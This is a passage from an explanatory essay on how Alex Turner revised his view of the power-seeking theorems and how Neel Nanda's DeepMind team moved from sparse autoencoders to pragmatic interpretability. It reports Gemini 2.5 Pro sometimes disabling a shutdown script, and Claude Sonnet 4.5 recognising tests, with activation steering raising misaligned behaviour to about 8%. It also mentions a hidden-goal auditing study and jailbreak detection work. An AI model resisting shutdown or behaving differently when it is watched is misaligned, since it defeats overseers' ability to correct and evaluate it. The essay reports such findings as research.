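The argument also works without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 to the four end states, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy keeps the robot on. Turner and colleagues proved that swapping rewards in this way gives similar results in many larger environments. In the video game *Pac-Man*, touching a ghost leaves the player stuck on a "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible, so avoiding the ghosts is optimal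 for most reward functions.

Seeking power isn't always optimal. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plainer guide to the theorems, Turner gives an example in which, under a particular distribution of rewards, the best policy has about a 91% chance of choosing a dead end over a path that keeps a choice open. The results also depend on how the environment is modeled. If a model gave a robot three ways to be off and only one way to be on, the same reasoning would show that the best policy usually switches it off.

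### Turner's change of mind

A theorem about optimal policies helps predict what real AI systems will do only if training tends to produce something like an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues called optimal policies "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. They acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal, but expected their main conclusions to apply to those systems anyway.

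Turner expressed a related doubt on the podcast AXRP (2021) in September 2021, before the paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference that December. He called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the behaviour people want from advanced AI. But he drew on the theorems to explain why, so he evidently still thought they were relevant to real systems.

By 2022 he had a deeper objection, which he set out in the essay "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target". In reinforcement learning, developers let a network act, then adjust its internal numbers to make whatever earned reward more likely. This gives the network habits, but does not necessarily make it try to get reward. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.9 for settling in the first room and 0.6 for the second. Early in training it happens to enter the second room, and each visit strengthens the habit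 until it never tries the first, even though the optimal policy would go there. To predict what the robot would do about an off switch, developers would need to know which habits it had learned, and they cannot work that out from the reward function alone.

On 16 May 2023 Turner put a note at the top of his guide to the theorems, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed the 2022 essay. Turner and colleagues also revised the paper to point out that optimal policies can be very different from those real systems learn. In October 2024 Turner wrote that he was proud of the work but sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people.

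Turner gave up the claim that the proofs help forecast how trained AI will behave, which was the main reason for anyone worried about AI to read them. He has never said that the proofs themselves are wrong. His objection removes one argument that trained systems will resist shutdown, but it is not evidence that they won't.

### What he kept

Turner still thinks that part of the mathematics might apply to real systems. His follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability, which means that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can switch a decision-maker from one outcome to another. In one example, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of its six settings lead to B, even though it isn't maximising anything. The theorems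 do not apply to a procedure that always chooses A, because it is not retargetable.

Suppose that whenever training teaches the robot to switch off, swapping two of the rewards would have taught it to settle in the first room instead, and that similar swaps would have led it to the second and third rooms. Then for every reward setting that leads to shutdown, there are at least three that don't, so the robot avoids shutdown in at least three-quarters of the settings, however clumsy the training is. The theorems even cover agents that pick the best of a few random plans.

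Someone would still have to show that real training is retargetable in this way. Developers also choose settings on purpose, so counting settings is a poor guide to what they will do. Turner and colleagues made this point about reward functions in the first paper, though they thought it might be hard to specify a reward function that did not encourage harmful power-seeking.

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind tried to bring the argument closer to real training. They assumed that an agent had learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it had received, and proved that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof requires the agent to have a goal that stays the same from one situation to the next, though this goal need not be the reward function itself. Turner doubts that trained networks have such goals.

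The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024, on separate grounds, that theorems of this kind do not show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. In these models an agent gains power by keeping its options open, which need not take anything away from anyone else. Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this in the first paper, writing that they did not yet understand whether power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. Thorstad's objection would still matter if training did produce optimal policies, so answering Turner's objection would not be enough to defend the argument.

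Citation counts cannot show how many readers have changed their minds as Turner did. An author may cite the paper for what it proves about optimal policies, which Turner still accepts, or as evidence that trained systems will seek power, which he doesn't. Someone would have to read the citing sentences in papers written since May 2023 and record which mention his doubts. Hardwicke and colleagues read citing sentences in this way for psychology. Some authors may have read a copy from before the revision. Others could have seen the warning without opening it, because the warning is part of the paper's bibliographic record and library catalogues reproduce it.

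It is too early to say which of the four responses fits this case. Even if everyone agreed with Turner, estimates of the danger might barely change, because people believed Omohundro's informal argument for years before anyone proved theorems to support it.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Nanda's change of mind concerned a much larger research programme. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on its podcast that he entered the field in about 2020 and had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable. Then he saw work on image-recognition networks by Chris Olah, later his boss at Anthropic. Some of the artificial neurons in these networks responded to curves, and one responded to pictures of Donald Trump. Nanda later took apart a small network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2, and found that it used trigonometry. He began to hope that researchers could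 understand everything important inside a large model.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The model has far more concepts than numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts, and researchers can't interpret the numbers one at a time.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a neural network used to untangle the activations of another network. It converts the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then approximately rebuilds the originals from the few nonzero entries. It is trained to rebuild them accurately while using as few entries as possible. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will represent one concept that people can understand.

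Suppose a model has two activations but three concepts. "Dog" is stored as (1, 0), "cat" as (0, 1) and "pet" as (0.7, 0.7). If the activations are (0.7, 0.7), an SAE could rebuild them perfectly by combining 0.7 of "dog" with 0.7 of "cat". It could also use "pet" alone, which needs only one entry, so training favours "pet". "Pet" is correct if the text is about pets in general, but wrong if it is about a particular dog and a particular cat. Both reconstructions are perfect, so accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the concepts the model is using.

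### The tests that lowered DeepMind's confidence

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active latents. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, reported trying SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. Many of the requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets with different jailbreaks.

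The researchers compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a much older tool, the linear probe. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total means the prompt is probably harmful. The researchers expected probes to pick up accidental features of the training prompts. They thought a detector using only a few SAE latents would ignore these features and cope better with new jailbreaks.

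The probe detected harmful prompts better than detectors built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. On unfamiliar prompts, it had a 0.999 chance of rating a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A detector with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

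The team also ran probes on activations that an SAE had rebuilt, to see whether the SAE had lost anything important.

| Prompts | Probe on the original activations | Performance lost with the standard SAE | Performance lost after further training on chat data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| New datasets and jailbreaks | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

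The standard SAE discarded almost nothing that mattered for familiar kinds of prompt, but the loss was about 27 times as large for unfamiliar ones. A researcher who checked the SAE only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the problem.

SAEs did no better across the 113 tasks in Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, than they had at detecting harmful intent. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to identifying basketball players. The researchers asked whether adding SAEs to five standard methods would help someone who uses whichever detector does best on a validation set. With plenty of balanced data, this person would pick an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than with the standard methods alone. SAEs also gave no overall advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

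The same researchers had published more encouraging results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described the new ones as "substantially more negative". Nanda was also an author of this study, so it is not fully independent of his team's work.

SAEs did help find mistakes in data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The DeepMind team removed such clues before running the comparison, which probably helped the probes as well. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws.

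The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not think SAEs were useless.

### Whether the tests were fair

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might fail the probing test. The test is based on the assumption that a detector will work better in new situations if it relies on a few understandable concepts, which could be false even if the SAE had found every concept in the model. He thought the results were evidence against interpretability in general at least as much as against SAEs.

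Another reader pointed out that a model may represent harmful intent slightly differently from how people understand it. A probe learns the human concept because people label its training data, so an SAE that correctly finds the model's version might score worse. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Nanda answered that the probing result was only one of his reasons. SAEs had failed at other tasks, including removing dangerous knowledge from models, and their known defects included failing to capture some concepts. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

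These objections weaken the case against SAEs as a way of finding what a model represents, but they don't explain the losses in the table. There, the same kind of probe was worse at detecting the same human idea after the SAE had rebuilt the activations than before. The SAE had therefore lost some of the information, regardless of which concepts the model uses.

The best evidence for SAEs came from an experiment at Anthropic that Marks helped lead. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and several teams competed to discover it. A team with SAEs won easily. Marks later acknowledged that searching the model's training data by meaning also worked well. Both results fit Nanda's later view that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and that simpler tools are better for studying something already identified.

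### From full understanding to practical tasks

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well". The better-known verdict, that it is "probably dead", comes from interviewer Rob Wiblin's introduction. Nanda said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal".

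Nanda no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model was honest, partly because models do many things at once. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model may look up the fact, associate the word "Jordan" with basketball, and favour basketball because it is a common sport. Understanding the answer completely would mean tracing every such influence. Researchers who understood 90% of a model could still miss deception in the other 10%. Nanda did not expect any other method to guarantee honesty either.

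In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers would start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable task on current models to stand in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether this meant giving up. They were giving up on completely reverse-engineering models, but thought they now had a better chance of making AI safe. Nanda presented the new approach the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

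The main example given by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations associated with that recognition, then subtracted the pattern while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In 2024, Nanda's team would have predicted that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would make such a task easier, but SAEs did not beat this simple method. Nanda's team acknowledged that the subtraction itself might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, but considered that unlikely in this case.

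The other example concerned shutdown avoidance, the behaviour in Turner's theorems. Researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro some maths problems and warned it that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after a similar clarification. Gemini's behaviour looked like what Turner had proved about optimal policies, but unclear instructions explained it, and the team found this without looking inside the model.

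Nanda was a founder of the field, but his team credited Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris, Rohin Shah and others with making the same criticisms earlier. Shah co-wrote both Turner's original paper and DeepMind's report on SAEs. People who now agree with Nanda may therefore have heard the case from someone else, or may have reached the same conclusion from their own failed experiments. One researcher who replied to Marks had moved away from interpretability because their own experiments had failed.

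### What pragmatism might give up

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal later that week. He compared testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing messages, where each experiment reveals only a little and may mislead. A proper debugger, he argued, shows immediately which assumptions are wrong. He also argued that future systems will differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method is more likely to keep working if people understand why it works.

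Gao thought the ambitious approach already had ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can delete everything outside the part of a network that supposedly performs a task, then check whether the network can still do it. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using over 1,500 channels, in more than two dozen components of 64 channels each. Gao and his colleagues explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did so by training new models with very few connections, which he conceded makes comparison with ordinary models harder. Every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues could devise.

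One reader replied that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. The reader added that if "full understanding" only means being able to get fairly reliable answers to particular questions, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach. Gao's results show that researchers can build small networks that are much easier to understand. He thought it might be possible to extend the method to part of an existing model, and if that worked, it would be much stronger evidence for his side.

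Richard Ngo worried more broadly about a loss of ambition. In a comment on DeepMind's announcement, he argued that asking in advance how research will pay off steers people away from the most important discoveries. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have said how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. These examples leave out equally curious people who found nothing. Ngo also wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up", whereas older researchers such as those at MIRI at least knew what they had given up on. He later said that he had put this badly and that DeepMind's plan was not his main target.

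Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo doubted that small improvements would reliably do so. He thought interpretability and MIRI-style theory were almost the only parts of AI safety that were clearly beneficial, because work without a principled basis could easily do harm.

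Shah was surprised that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah argued that if the outcome is so uncertain, many ordinary improvements should be able to change it. That argument fails if nobody can tell which changes are improvements, and Ngo's doubts came close to that view.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. Lindsey's team often begins by exploring whatever seems strange about a model, without a fixed task, and uses a practical test only at the end. Nanda's team thought this worked well for people with unusually good judgement and early access to new models. They also wanted some of the field to keep trying to reverse-engineer networks, but disagreed among themselves about how much. They asked only that researchers judge ambitious projects by results on practical tasks as well as by reconstruction error.

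### How the field has responded so far

Nanda's own team also changed its mind. Many of its members had run the experiments that changed his, so they had little need to defer to him. But he led the team, so members who disagreed might still have changed projects. The team renamed its list of reports on the forum LessWrong from *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* to *GDM Interp Progress Updates*. It had explained at length why it no longer cared whether its work counted as mechanistic, so the new title was not a case of silent dropping.

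Outside the team, the early response looks more like a split. Gao's group and others kept the goal of full understanding, while Lindsey's group was already doing the kind of work that DeepMind recommended. In January 2026 researchers published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted. AlgZoo shows that people are still pursuing full understanding, but large language models have billions of parameters, so the goal is still far away.

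The split is milder than Chomsky's quarrel with the generative semanticists. Nanda's side wants some ambitious research to continue, and Gao's side does not deny that simple tools are useful. SAEs also remain in use, though they have lost priority. Three weeks after announcing the pivot, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large new set of interpretability tools that includes SAEs.

A year is too short to tell whether these groups will last. Researchers often finish projects they began before a change of direction, so papers from 2026 partly reflect decisions made in 2024 and 2025. A count of new papers on SAEs would also mix attempts to reverse-engineer models with the practical uses that Nanda recommends. Better evidence would come from tracking what the people who published on SAEs in 2024 chose to work on next. Job advertisements and calls for grant applications would show whether laboratories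 and funders were still paying for full reverse-engineering or only for work tied to practical tasks.
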